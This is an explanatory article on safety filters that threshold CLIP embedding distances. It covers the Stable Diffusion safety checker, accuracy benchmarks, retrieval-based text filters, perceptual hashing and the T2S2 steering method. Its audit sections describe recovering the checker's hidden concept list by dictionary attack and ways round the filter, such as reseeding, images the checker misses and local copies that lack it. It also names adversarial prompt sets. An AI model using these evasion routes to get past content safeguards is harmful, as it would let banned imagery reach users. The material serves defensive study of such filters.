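# Safety rules defined by distances in a frozen embedding model

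## What an encoder is and how a distance becomes a safety rule

A distance-based safety rule stops a generative model (a program that produces images, text or other media) from releasing outputs that resemble a banned concept too closely. A second neural network, called an encoder, turns an image or a piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers that can serve as coordinates. The developer stores the vector of a concept such as nudity, computes the vector of each new output, and blocks the output if the two vectors point in directions that are too similar.

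Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released publicly in August 2022, came with a filter of this kind. Its developers did not document the filter, but Rando, Paleka and colleagues reconstructed it from the source code (*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, 2022). The filter compares every finished image with 17 stored vectors and blacks the image out if its similarity to any one of them exceeds that vector's threshold.

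### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An input's embedding is the vector that an encoder produces for it. Stable Diffusion's filter takes its embeddings from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors of the same length, so a program can compare a picture directly with a phrase. In one widely used version, ViT-L/14, an embedding has 768 numbers. The useful information is in the direction of the whole vector, and a single number usually means little on its own. Pictures of similar things tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions.

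Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so doubling every number in an embedding doesn't change it.

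In practice, programs first divide each vector by its own length, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosts a copy of the Stable Diffusion filter called the *safety checker*, whose code does this. Its function is called "cosine distance" but returns a similarity, a common source of confusion. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance equals 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so "too close" and "similarity above the threshold" are the same condition.

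### Contrastive training

Directions acquire their meaning during training. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) gives the method in a few lines of pseudocode. At each training step, the two encoders embed a batch of N images and their N captions, and the program computes the cosine between every image and every caption. This produces N² scores, of which N belong to matched pairs and the rest to mismatched ones. A batch of three pairs, for example, has three matched scores and six mismatched ones. Training adjusts the weights of both encoders (the adjustable numbers inside the networks) to raise the matched scores and lower the mismatched ones.

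More exactly, the program multiplies each cosine by a scale factor s and turns the scores for one image into probabilities over the captions:

P(caption j | image i) = exp(s · cos(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)) / Σₘ exp(s · cos(Iᵢ, Tₘ))

The loss combines the average −log P for the correct caption with the same quantity computed in the other direction, from captions to images.

This objective rewards relative scores. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.25 with its own caption and 0.15 and 0.10 with the two others in the batch. With s = 100, the ceiling that OpenAI imposed, the correct caption already gets a probability above 99.99 per cent, so further training on this batch would do almost nothing to raise the 0.25. A picture and a phrase can therefore match well and still score far below 1. Scores are also low because image and text embeddings stay systematically apart in CLIP, a "modality gap" that Sharma and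 Saxena (2026) confirm in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*. Thresholds that look very low to a newcomer are therefore normal. Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, forbid images at a similarity of 0.19. In their work, images that Stable Diffusion generated from ordinary captions had an average similarity of about 0.26 to those captions.

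After training, a user can classify images with typed phrases. To sort photographs into cats and dogs, the user embeds "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and gives each photograph the label with the higher cosine. A safety rule uses the same comparison, but it must determine whether a single phrase fits well enough rather than which of several fits best. It therefore needs an absolute threshold, which contrastive training does not supply.

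### The forbidden region

Let f be the encoder, x an output, and c₁, c₂ and so on the stored concept vectors, each with its own threshold tₖ. The rule forbids x if

cos(f(x), cₖ) > tₖ for at least one k.

The forbidden region is the set of all embeddings that meet this condition. Sakurai and colleagues use the same condition with one threshold for every concept, and call the rest of the space a "safe zone".

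Cosine depends only on direction, so every embedding can be treated as a point on a sphere of radius 1. The points whose cosine with cₖ exceeds tₖ form a round cap centred on cₖ, and a higher threshold gives a smaller cap. The forbidden region is the union of all these caps.

An example in three dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let c₁ = (1, 0, 0) stand for nudity with a threshold of 0.8, and c₂ = (0, 1, 0) for Mickey Mouse with a threshold of 0.9. The first cap reaches about 37 degrees from its centre and covers 10 per cent of the sphere. The second reaches about 26 degrees and covers 5 per cent. The centres are 90 degrees apart, so the caps do not overlap and the forbidden region is 15 per cent of the surface. Four outputs then fare as follows:

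| Output | Embedding | Length | Cosine with c₁ | Cosine with c₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 2, 3) | 7 | 0.86 | 0.29 | Forbidden (nudity) |
| B | (2, 14, 5) | 15 | 0.13 | 0.93 | Forbidden (Mickey Mouse) |
| C | (4, 8, 1) | 9 | 0.44 | 0.89 | Allowed, narrowly |
| D | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Allowed |

Output C would fall inside the second cap if the developer lowered that cap's threshold to 0.88. Output D is moderately similar to both concepts and lies between the two caps. It passes because the rule checks each concept separately and doesn't add the two similarities together.

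A threshold of 0.19 gives a cap covering about 40 per cent of an ordinary sphere, but less than a ten-millionth of a sphere in 768 dimensions, because almost all directions in such a space are nearly at right angles to any given one. A developer can still infer very little from the size of a cap about how many images it will catch, because real embeddings crowd into narrow cones, one for images and another for text, as Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*. The developer can find out only by running images through the rule.

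### Misses and false alarms

People judge an output harmful by looking at what it depicts and applying a law, a company policy or their own standards. The rule checks only whether the output's embedding lies in the forbidden region. A miss is a harmful output whose embedding lies outside the region, and a false alarm is a benign output whose embedding lies inside it. If D in the table is a nude Mickey Mouse that the developer's policy bans, it is a miss, and if A is a page from an anatomy textbook, it is probably a false alarm. Coverage is the share of harmful outputs that the region contains, and selectivity is how well it excludes benign ones.

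Both errors occur in deployed systems. Rando and colleagues got explicit images past the Stable Diffusion filter and found harmless pictures that it blocked. Some misses happen because nobody stored a vector for the harm, and others because the image's embedding lies too far from the right concept's vector. Adding a concept can fix the first kind, while the second calls for a lower threshold, a better concept vector or a different encoder.

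Lowering the threshold tₖ enlarges a cap, so it can only remove misses and add false alarms, and raising tₖ does the opposite. Boykis (2022) points to an adjustment value in the filter's code, zero by default, with a programmer's comment that a higher value makes the filter stronger but also blocks more benign images. Reducing both errors at once requires moving the caps or changing how the encoder arranges the images.

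The harmful set has no sharp boundary, since reasonable people disagree about images such as a nude in a museum. The rule's error rates therefore depend on who judges the images. Even so, nearly everyone would agree that the rule gets some images wrong.

### Why developers freeze the encoder and measure distances

An encoder is frozen when its weights no longer change. The filter code on Hugging Face also fixes the concept vectors by marking them as untrainable. An alternative would be to train a classifier for each banned category on thousands of labeled harmful and harmless images.

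The main attraction of the distance rule is that it needs little or no labelled data, because CLIP has already learned a great deal about what pictures show. In OpenAI's tests, a classifier made only from typed class names did about as well, averaged over a range of image-recognition datasets, as one trained on CLIP's image embeddings with four labelled examples per class. A developer with more than a handful of good examples could therefore expect to do better by training a classifier.

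New concepts are easy to add. Sakurai and colleagues built their concept library by typing the word "nudity" for one task and the name of a character or artist for others. The wording still matters, and for artists the name alone worked better than "a painting in the style of" followed by the name. A developer can also average the embeddings of several phrases or example images into one vector, called a centroid, but this works less well the more varied the concept is.

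Running the check also takes little compute. Most of it goes to encoding the image, which happens once however many concepts are on the list. Each further concept adds one dot product, so a thousand concepts of 768 numbers each add 768,000 multiplications, which is very few for a system whose image encoder alone has about 300 million weights.

Adding a concept is easy, but it can have side effects. Sakurai and colleagues used their library to alter images during generation and measured quality with FID, which rises as the overall statistics of generated images move further from those of real photographs. With nudity, Mickey Mouse and Elsa on the list, the score was 12.8, about the same as with no list. Adding Pablo Picasso raised it to 27.2. They think this is probably because each new concept removes another piece of the safe zone, which pushes the generator towards unnatural images.

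Keeping the encoder frozen once the rule is in place is also practical, because stored vectors and thresholds are valid only for the encoder that produced them. A frozen encoder gives the same image the same embedding every time. If a developer retrains the encoder, every embedding moves, and the developer must recompute and retest all the concepts and thresholds.

Freezing the encoder also freezes its errors. If a harmful image and a harmless one receive the same embedding, no choice of concept vectors or thresholds can separate them, and the rule will misclassify one of them. CLIP has known weaknesses of this kind. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports weak results on counting objects and other abstract tasks, and trouble with words that have several meanings, such as "crane", which may be a bird or a machine. A developer who enters "shooting" as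 a banned concept may well get a vector that mixes gunfire with basketball and photography. Sakurai and colleagues list the CLIP encoder's ambiguity as a limitation of their method, which can let indirect requests through or suppress harmless features of an image.

### Diffusion models and the three uses of the rule

Much of the research on these rules concerns diffusion models, the type of image generator that includes Stable Diffusion. Developers train such a model by adding random noise to real images and teaching a network to predict the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each denoising step. The model that Ho, Jain and Abbeel present in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) uses 1,000 steps, and the experiments of Sakurai and colleagues use 28. With text conditioning, the network also receives an embedding of the user's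 prompt at every step, which steers the image towards what the prompt describes. Partway through, the noisy image equals √a · (clean image) + √(1 − a) · (noise), where a is a known number between 0 and 1 that grows as the noise is removed. Substituting the network's predicted noise and solving for the clean image gives the clean-image estimate, (noisy image − √(1 − a) · predicted noise) / √a. This estimate is a preview of the finished image and is available at every step. Ho and colleagues found that large-scale features appear in it first and details last, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly describes generation as the gradual refinement of coarse structure. An encoder can therefore often recognise the subject of an image well before the image is finished, although the earliest previews may be too vague to judge.

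Developers use the forbidden region in three ways. A filter encodes each finished output and withholds it if the embedding lies inside the region. Steering applies the same test to the clean-image estimates and, if one falls inside, changes the sampling steps or the text conditioning so that the final image lands outside. Concept erasure edits prompts or the generator's weights, using the concept vector as the target, to stop the model from producing the concept even when a user asks for it.

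## Filters that compare an output with stored concept vectors

The Stable Diffusion safety checker runs once, on the finished image. Stability AI announced a release for researchers on 10 August 2022 and opened the model to everyone on 22 August. Rando and colleagues found that the developers had added the checker only three days before the public release. The checker's code is short and public, so anyone can trace how it reaches a decision.

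### How the checker decides

The program first adjusts the image's pixel values to resemble those of CLIP's training images. CLIP's image encoder then embeds the image, and the program compares that embedding with 20 stored vectors, each of which CLIP's text encoder produced from a word or short phrase.

Seventeen of them are the concept vectors that can get an image blacked out, and they stand for sexual concepts such as "nude" and "explicit content". The other three, called "special care" vectors, stand for depictions of children. A match with a special-care vector doesn't block anything by itself, but it lowers all 17 of the other thresholds by 0.01. In pseudocode:

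```
v = CLIP embedding of image x, scaled to length 1
strictness = 0
for each special-care vector s with threshold r:
    if v · s > r:  strictness = 0.01
for each concept vector c with threshold t:
    if v · c > t − strictness:  return a black image
return x
```

The pseudocode in Rando and colleagues' appendix has the special-care condition backwards, applying the stricter test when no child is detected. Boykis's *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* reprints the original Python code, which applies the condition as described above. The version in Bumblebee, a library for running models in the programming language Elixir, also applies it this way.

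Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.184 with "nude", whose threshold is 0.19, and 0.215 with "young child", whose threshold is 0.22. Neither test fires, so the user sees the image. If the second cosine were 0.225, the special-care test would fire, the threshold for "nude" would drop to 0.18, and the program would black out the image. An ordinary family photograph might score 0.25 for "young child" and 0.12 for "nude" and would pass.

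The 17 thresholds, labeled "hand-engineered" in a comment in the Bumblebee code, range from 0.18 to 0.22. They differ because the same score can mean different things for different phrases. The 0.01 adjustment is a quarter of that range and affects only images already near a boundary. It widens the angular radius of the cap around "nude" from about 79.0 to 79.6 degrees.

When an image fails the test, the user gets a black picture and a message suggesting another prompt or another seed (the number that fixes the random noise from which generation starts). Each new seed gives the user another chance to get past the filter. If the filter caught nine in ten of the explicit images from a prompt, a user would need ten attempts on average to get one through.

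### What the 2022 audit found

The developers published the 20 vectors but not the phrases behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the phrases with a dictionary attack, which hackers use to guess weak passwords. They collected the 10,000 most common English words, lists of profanities and body parts, and the names of large Reddit forums, and embedded every entry with the text encoder that had produced the vectors. A cosine of 1 with a stored vector meant they had found its phrase. When no single word matched exactly, they used the best-scoring words to choose combinations to try. One pass through the list took about a minute on a rented graphics processor.

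This gave exact matches for 15 of the 17 concepts and two of the three special-care phrases. The guesses for the rest were close, with cosines between 0.93 and 0.95. The researchers later learned that LAION, which supplies image datasets for training models, had the full list in a public repository that nobody had linked to the filter. The list confirmed the exact matches and corrected the guesses. "Naked person" had a cosine of 0.93 with its target, which was "naked child", so two phrases can be this close in CLIP and still differ in the word that matters most to a safety policy.

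All 17 concepts were sexual. The checker had no vector for violence, gore or any other disturbing subject, so it didn't block such images when the auditors generated them, including images of violence against children. The special-care vectors couldn't prevent this because they only tighten the tests for sexual content. The checker also missed some sexual images, partly because unrelated detail in a scene lowers an image's score.

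The audit's clearest false alarms involved Donald Trump. Rando and colleagues generated 15 harmless pictures of Trump in swimwear, and the checker blocked 8 of them. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, an unnamed man or an unnamed woman. Fifteen images are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the contrast is unlikely to be due to chance. All the blocked pictures that the researchers show exceeded the threshold for "nsfw" (not safe for work), and some also came close to "uncensored" and "18+".

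These three are labels that people attach to web pages, and they don't describe anything visible. Their vectors probably reflect the kinds of pictures that carried such labels in CLIP's training data, which may be why they matched a picture of a politician in swimming trunks. Two abstract images also set off the filter, matching a special-care concept as well as "nude". Boykis tried to make a picture of dolphins and got a black square, with no indication of which concept had matched.

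When Rando and colleagues reported their findings, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. They said they had hidden the list to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers called this a valid point but thought hiding the list did more harm than good. Someone building an application on Stable Diffusion couldn't tell that violence was missing from the list, so had no reason to add a second filter for it. The researchers also warned that a hidden list could be used for censorship, and cited the old principle in computer security that a system's safety should not depend on keeping its design secret.

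The auditors' argument is stronger. Publishing the list behind a content warning would have spared users the words just as well, and anyone with a graphics processor could uncover the hidden list in about a minute. Even if the list had stayed secret, the filter wouldn't have been much harder to evade, since the auditors' method didn't require knowing the concepts.

### Measured accuracy

The audit collected examples and did not estimate error rates. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, did so with about 10,000 real and AI-generated images, which they sorted by hand into safe images and 11 categories of unsafe ones. They scored the checker only on the sexual category, because it covers no other. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of blocked images that are really unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe images that the filter blocks):

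F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

On real images, the checker scored 0.833, second to GPT-4V, then OpenAI's vision-language model, among the seven systems tested on this category. On AI-generated images, it scored 0.727 and came fifth. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.727 would mean that the checker missed 27 per cent of the unsafe images and that 27 per cent of the images it blocked were safe.

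The checker was weaker on the kind of image it was built to check. Qu and colleagues examined the combined errors of the checker and two similar detectors, and found many generated nudes in a painterly style as well as grids of several small pictures. The labels are somewhat uncertain, because agreement among the annotators was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

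Even so, the detector scored 0.785 on the two sets combined, a respectable result for a method that uses 17 phrases and some hand-set numbers. Three of the other detectors were trained on labelled images, and all three scored lower. GPT-4V scored 0.847, but classifying 1,000 images with it cost about $20 and took 50 minutes.

The checker does much worse when the harm is not only sexual. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. The study's prompts covered violence, hate, politics and disturbing scenes as well as sex. The checker agreed with the human labels on 59.0 per cent of the images, compared with 73.5 per cent for a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion and 89.2 per cent for an online moderation API. The missing concepts probably account for much of the gap. Agreement also depends on the mix of images, because a filter that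 never blocked anything would still match the human labels on every safe image.

### Whether the checker is still in use

The checker is almost certainly still available in 2026 as part of Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library for running image generators. An older edition of the *Diffusers documentation* lists it as a component of the standard Stable Diffusion pipeline, required by default. *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the page for a related pipeline, still listed a required checker in May 2026, although Hugging Face no longer maintained that pipeline. CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-3*, the page for one of the original models, was still online in July and recommended running the model with Diffusers.

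Diffusers is under active development. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records version 0.42.1 on 27 October, and the notes for the previous version include work on the Stable Diffusion tests. Those notes also list support for new generators such as FLUX.3 but don't mention the checker. The checker seems to remain in use mainly as the default filter for an old family of models, though developers have also copied its code into later projects. Nobody appears to have counted how many applications still run it. People who run the model on their own computers can avoid the filter, since Boykis notes that the directly downloadable version doesn't have one.

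### Text filters that look for the nearest examples

A text filter can apply the same kind of test to a user's prompt or a model's answer. Developers usually store many example texts instead of a few concept names. The program embeds the new text, finds the stored examples closest to it (its nearest neighbours), and blocks the text if enough of them are harmful. Each example covers a small region, so the forbidden region can follow the examples in an irregular shape.

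Buonocore and Parimbelli (2025), in *RAR*, built such a filter and measured its errors. It extends retrieval-augmented generation, a common design in which a program looks up documents related to a question and passes them to a language model along with the question. They added "negative documents" to the collection, which describe a harmful intention and carry a tag saying so. If a question retrieves too many negative documents, or if one of them ranks high enough, the program rejects the question before it reaches the language model.

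The harmless documents in the collection also help prevent false alarms. A student's question about chemical reactions that release energy may lie fairly close to a document about making explosives. If several ordinary chemistry texts lie closer, they fill the top places in the ranking and the filter lets the question through. An operator can therefore fix a false alarm by adding harmless documents near the question, without changing the filter elsewhere. The operator can also see which document caused a rejection.

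Buonocore and Parimbelli tested the filter with HarmfulQA, a collection of 1,960 harmful questions on 98 subtopics. A language model without safety training wrote a negative document for each subtopic, and they set aside a tenth of the material for testing. They compared the filter with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own refusals and with Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text.

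| Method | Harmful questions blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-document filter | 88.8% | 27.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.5% | 2.2% |
| Filter first, then Claude | 90.8% | 28.1% |

The filter caught more harmful questions than the other two single methods, but it rejected harmless ones four times as often as Claude did, which would be a problem in a general-purpose assistant. If 100 of every 10,000 questions were harmful, the filter would, at these rates, block about 89 of them along with about 2,673 harmless questions, so about 97 per cent of its rejections would be mistakes. Buonocore and Parimbelli attribute the false alarms to a deliberately cautious threshold and suggest the method for high-risk or specialised uses, where operators may accept more false alarms.

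Even the 88.8 per cent figure probably overstates how well the filter works. The researchers set the thresholds after seeing how the test questions scored, and every test question came from a subtopic for which the collection already held a negative document. The experiment therefore didn't test how the filter would handle a kind of harm missing from the collection, and the researchers name this dependence on the collection as a key limitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama Guard 3 also date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

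Another design uses distance only to find relevant examples, and a language model then classifies the prompt. *Class-RAG* (2024) describes a system that retrieves the nearest safe and unsafe prompts from its library, each stored with a label and an explanation. A version of Llama 3 trained for the task then classifies the new prompt. A prompt that is close to a harmful example can still pass if the model classifies it as safe.

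### Matching known items

For decades, platforms have used a different kind of distance test to find copies of files already judged illegal or harmful, such as images of child sexual abuse or terrorist videos. They usually compare perceptual hashes, which are short strings of bits that change little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ are well-known examples.

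PDQ shrinks a picture to a grey grid of 64 by 64 points and describes it as a mixture of light and dark wave patterns. It keeps the 256 coarsest patterns and writes a 1 for each whose strength is above the median and a 0 for the others. These 256 bits are the picture's hash. To compare two pictures, a program counts the bits that differ between their hashes, which is called the Hamming distance. The recommended rule treats a distance of 31 or less as a match.

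Two unrelated hashes differ in about 128 bits on average. If the bits were independent and random, two unrelated pictures would match with a probability of roughly 1 in 10³⁷. Hashes of real pictures are less random, and nearly blank pictures can collide, but the calculation shows how small the matching region around a single file is. A hash match is far more conclusive than the distance in CLIP between an image and the word "nude".

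Because hashes are this precise, each one matches only the file it came from or a near-exact copy. A second photograph of the same scene from another angle will normally have a quite different hash, although its CLIP embedding may hardly change. Hash lists are therefore a poor main defence for an image generator, which makes new pictures. Concept vectors can catch such pictures.

The two methods also differ in what a person decides. A person has normally looked at each file on a hash list and decided that it is harmful, whereas the person who sets up a concept filter chooses only a phrase and a threshold, and nobody has reviewed most of the images that the filter will block.

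Some systems combine the two ideas by storing known items but comparing their embeddings. *MONET* (2026), a dataset of captioned images, used a check of this kind after trained detectors had removed unsafe pictures. The check started from a small set of sexual images and retrieved the 100 nearest neighbours by comparing embeddings from DINOv2, an image encoder. Manual inspection of these neighbours found nothing harmful. This result is reassuring about images that resemble the starting set, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the 118.6 million images.

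Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, do something similar for attacks on language models. Their employer, Microsoft, runs many services that can't share users' prompts with each other for privacy reasons, so one service may miss an attack that another has detected. Their program removes names and other personal details from a suspicious prompt, embeds the rest, and keeps only the sign of each number in the embedding, as 1 for positive and 0 otherwise. It then flips each bit at random with probability 1/(e^α + 1), where α is a privacy setting. At α = 2, about 12 per cent of the bits flip. A lower α makes the original prompt harder to reconstruct but also makes matching less accurate.

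The services exchange these bit strings and search their own records for prompts at a small Hamming distance. The method compares bits as PDQ does but gets them from a text encoder, so a paraphrase of a known attack can match even when it shares few words with the original. In tests, the method reached an F1 score of 0.94, against 0.77 for SimHash, an older text-fingerprinting method. In a simulation of a large company's traffic, it linked attacks correctly 79.2 per cent of the time, 93 per cent of the rate Gill and colleagues achieved without the privacy steps.

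## Steering an image away from a concept while it forms

A filter can only release or withhold a finished image, so a user whose image is blocked waits for the full generation and gets only a black square. The program could discard each blocked image and try again with a new seed. Given enough attempts, this yields the images the model would have produced without the filter, minus the forbidden ones, but it is slow when a prompt nearly always leads to forbidden images. Steering aims for a similar result in a single attempt by changing the generation while the diffusion model is still removing noise.

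### Deriving guidance from Bayes' rule

Let x be a finished image and z the noisy image partway through sampling. The network's prediction of the noise in z also gives the model's score, ∇ log p(z), which equals −(predicted noise) / √(1 − a), where a is a known number that grows as the noise disappears. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which a small change to z raises a quantity fastest, so the score points towards noisy images that are more probable under the model. The sampler follows the score from pure noise to a picture.

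Now let S be the event that the finished image is safe. Bayes' rule gives p(z | S) = p(z) · p(S | z) / p(S). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and p(S) drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on z:

∇ log p(z | S) = ∇ log p(z) + ∇ log p(S | z)

The first term is the model's ordinary score. The second is the guidance, the direction that most increases the chance of a safe result. A program can add this guidance at every step without retraining the generator.

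Safety doesn't have to be all or nothing. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, describe the general case, in which a loss L(x) measures how far a finished image breaks the rule. The aim is then to sample from a tilted distribution:

p*(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−L(x))

An image with a loss of 0 keeps its full weight, one with a loss of 2 keeps about 14 per cent of it, and one with an infinite loss never appears. The factor p(x) keeps the results close to what the model would have made without steering. For this target, the guidance term is

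∇ log E[exp(−L(x)) | z]

where E[… | z] is the average over all the finished images that z could still become.

Computing that average exactly would require completing the generation many times from every intermediate step. A classifier trained on noisy images could evaluate z directly, but training one gives up the convenience of a frozen encoder. CLIP was trained on clean images, and a half-denoised image is mostly noise, so the usual shortcut is to apply the encoder to the clean-image estimate x̂ and use −∇L(x̂) as the guidance. Backpropagation through the encoder and then the denoising network gives this gradient.

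The shortcut is approximate. Tweedie's formula shows that, for a perfectly trained network, x̂ is the average of all the finished images that z could become. The shortcut computes the loss of that average image, whereas the exact term averages the weights of the individual images.

Suppose that z is equally likely to become a clothed figure, with a cosine of 0.12 to "nudity", or a nude one, with a cosine of 0.24. The estimate is then a blend of the two pictures. If the blend has a cosine of 0.17 and the threshold is 0.19, the shortcut gives a loss of zero and doesn't push z, even though z has a 50% chance of becoming a forbidden image. The exact term would still push z towards the clothed figure.

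One proposed remedy is to average over random variations of x̂. Shen and colleagues argue that this fails for images because, in so many dimensions, nearly all the variations land on a thin shell around x̂, where real images are unlikely to be. They instead justify the shortcut as optimisation. Under certain smoothness assumptions, a gradient step lowers the loss of the current estimate, and late in sampling the denoising steps are too small to undo this reduction. In their experiments, the loss fluctuated at high noise and then fell quickly. A low final loss doesn't prove that the steering worked, since some gradients lower the loss without changing what the picture shows.

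### The hinge loss

To use the forbidden region for guidance, a developer needs a loss that is positive inside the region and zero outside it. The hinge loss has this property:

L(x̂) = Σₖ max(0, cos(f(x̂), cₖ) − tₖ)

Each concept adds to the loss the amount by which the image's similarity to it exceeds the threshold, or nothing if the similarity is lower. With thresholds of 0.19, an estimated image with a cosine similarity of 0.23 to "nudity" and 0.15 to "Mickey Mouse" has a loss of 0.04, all from nudity.

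The gradient is zero outside the region because the loss is flat there. For example, if the cosine with "Mickey Mouse" rises from 0.15 to 0.16, the maximum is still zero. Inside a cap, the loss rises with the cosine, so following the gradient downhill moves the embedding away from the cap's centre until it crosses the edge. A loss that added up the cosines would keep pushing every image, even a landscape that resembles none of the concepts, away from all of them.

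The loss also has to be on a suitable scale. A cosine of 0.24 exceeds the threshold by only 0.05, and exp(−0.05) is about 0.95, so tilting the distribution by the raw hinge loss would reduce such an image's weight by only about 5 per cent. Multiplying the loss by 100 would reduce the weight to less than 1 per cent of its original value. A developer can avoid choosing a scale by searching instead for any change that brings the loss to zero.

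### T2S2: detect, adjust, restart

Sakurai and colleagues take this second approach in Test-Time Scaling for Safety (T2S2), which they published in August 2026. T2S2 leaves the generator's weights alone and changes the text conditioning, the table of numbers that represents the prompt inside the generator. Its library for nudity is the single word "nudity", so the forbidden region is one cap. The threshold of 0.19 comes from the middle of the range that worked best in a sweep. The procedure has four steps:

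1. Start from random noise and denoise for up to 10 of the 28 steps. At each step, turn the clean-image estimate into pixels, embed it with CLIP and compute the hinge loss.
2. Stop at the first step where the loss is above zero. If there is no such step, finish the image as usual.
3. Hold the noisy image fixed at that step and adjust the text conditioning by gradient descent, until the loss reaches zero or a set number of updates runs out.
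4. Return to the original noise and start again with the new conditioning, for up to a set number of rounds.

Generation restarts because the coarse layout of the picture already exists by the time CLIP recognises the subject. The restart lets evidence from a later step influence the image from the beginning.

The adjustment in step 3 is a low-rank update. The conditioning is a matrix c with one row for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the update changes it to c + BA, where B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. Every token's change is a mixture of the same 32 directions. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, where c has 77 rows of 768 numbers, this reduces the count of adjustable numbers from 59,136 to 27,040. B starts at zero, so the first pass uses the user's prompt unchanged.

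Restricting the updates to low rank gave a better balance between safety and image quality than leaving them unrestricted. Sakurai and colleagues ran both versions 20 times on one prompt about nudity. The low-rank updates used mainly one or two directions and mostly changed the tokens that held words, while the unrestricted updates were spread thinly over many directions and over the padding that fills up short prompts.

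The published procedure doesn't guarantee that the final image is outside the forbidden region. It uses the latest conditioning after the last round even if the loss is still positive, and it never tests the finished image. A provider could address this with an ordinary filter at the end. The threshold also isn't comparable with the checker's threshold of 0.19 for "nude", because T2S2 averages CLIP's outputs over all the patches of an image, whereas CLIP was trained to match captions with a separate summary output.

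### How well T2S2 removes nudity

Sakurai and colleagues tested T2S2 on I2P, a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and on four sets of adversarial prompts. One of these, P4D (Prompting4Debugging), contains prompts optimised by a program to draw out forbidden content. The comparison included SAFREE, which filters the prompt's embedding, and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022). SLD-Max is its strongest setting. The first four columns of numbers give the share of images that a separate detector, NudeNet, flagged for nudity. FID and the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their captions, were computed on images generated from ordinary captions in the COCO dataset.

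| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | I2P | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.728 | 0.620 | 0.484 | 0.097 | 13.0 | 25.93 |
| SLD-Max | 0.657 | 0.367 | 0.438 | 0.053 | 52.97 | 24.25 |
| SAFREE | 0.544 | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.096 | 42.80 | 25.85 |
| T2S2-Medium | 0.197 | 0.139 | 0.140 | 0.041 | 12.23 | 25.28 |
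| T2S2-High | 0.054 | 0.101 | 0.069 | 0.032 | 12.92 | 25.25 |

The medium setting allows three rounds of three updates, and the high setting allows five rounds of five. On P4D, the high setting cut the detection rate from 0.728 to 0.054, far below either rival, with almost no change in FID. The pattern was similar on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the P4D rate fell from 0.448 to 0.061, compared with 0.244 for SLD-Max and 0.217 for SAFREE. Some methods that edit the generator's weights lowered detection rates further. GLoCE reached 0.007 on P4D with the older model, but its FID was 84.78.

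The steering did not use NudeNet, so T2S2 did not succeed merely by satisfying the detector that graded it. But the detector's definition of exposure is very broad. An image counted as exposed if NudeNet gave a probability of at least 0.5 to any of nine body parts, including feet, armpits, the belly and the male chest, so a picture of a swimmer would count as exposed. The test would also count an image as a success if the person had disappeared from it.

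The image quality comparison is less convincing than the detection rate comparison. Schramowski and colleagues also used 30,000 COCO images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured an FID of 18.76 with SLD-Max, against 14.43 without it. Sakurai and colleagues report 52.97 for the same setting. Differences in the sampler or the FID calculation may explain the gap, but T2S2's advantage over SLD in image quality is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

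Allowing more updates mainly slows unsafe requests. The median time for a P4D prompt rose from 1.91 seconds with one round of two updates to 7.06 seconds with ten rounds of three. For ordinary captions, it stayed between 1.8 and 1.9 seconds regardless of the update limit, because most of those images never trigger an update. An operator can raise the limit without slowing down most users.

### Several concepts and failure cases

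T2S2 also effectively removed cartoon characters from Stable Diffusion 3.5 images. A language model acting as judge recognised the banned character in 83.5 per cent of images without a defence and in none with T2S2 on its high setting. It still recognised the other characters 79.8 per cent of the time, down from 84.1. Artistic styles were harder to separate. Recognition of the banned artist's style fell from 57.8 to 9.6 per cent, but recognition of other artists' styles also fell, from 57.8 to 49.1.

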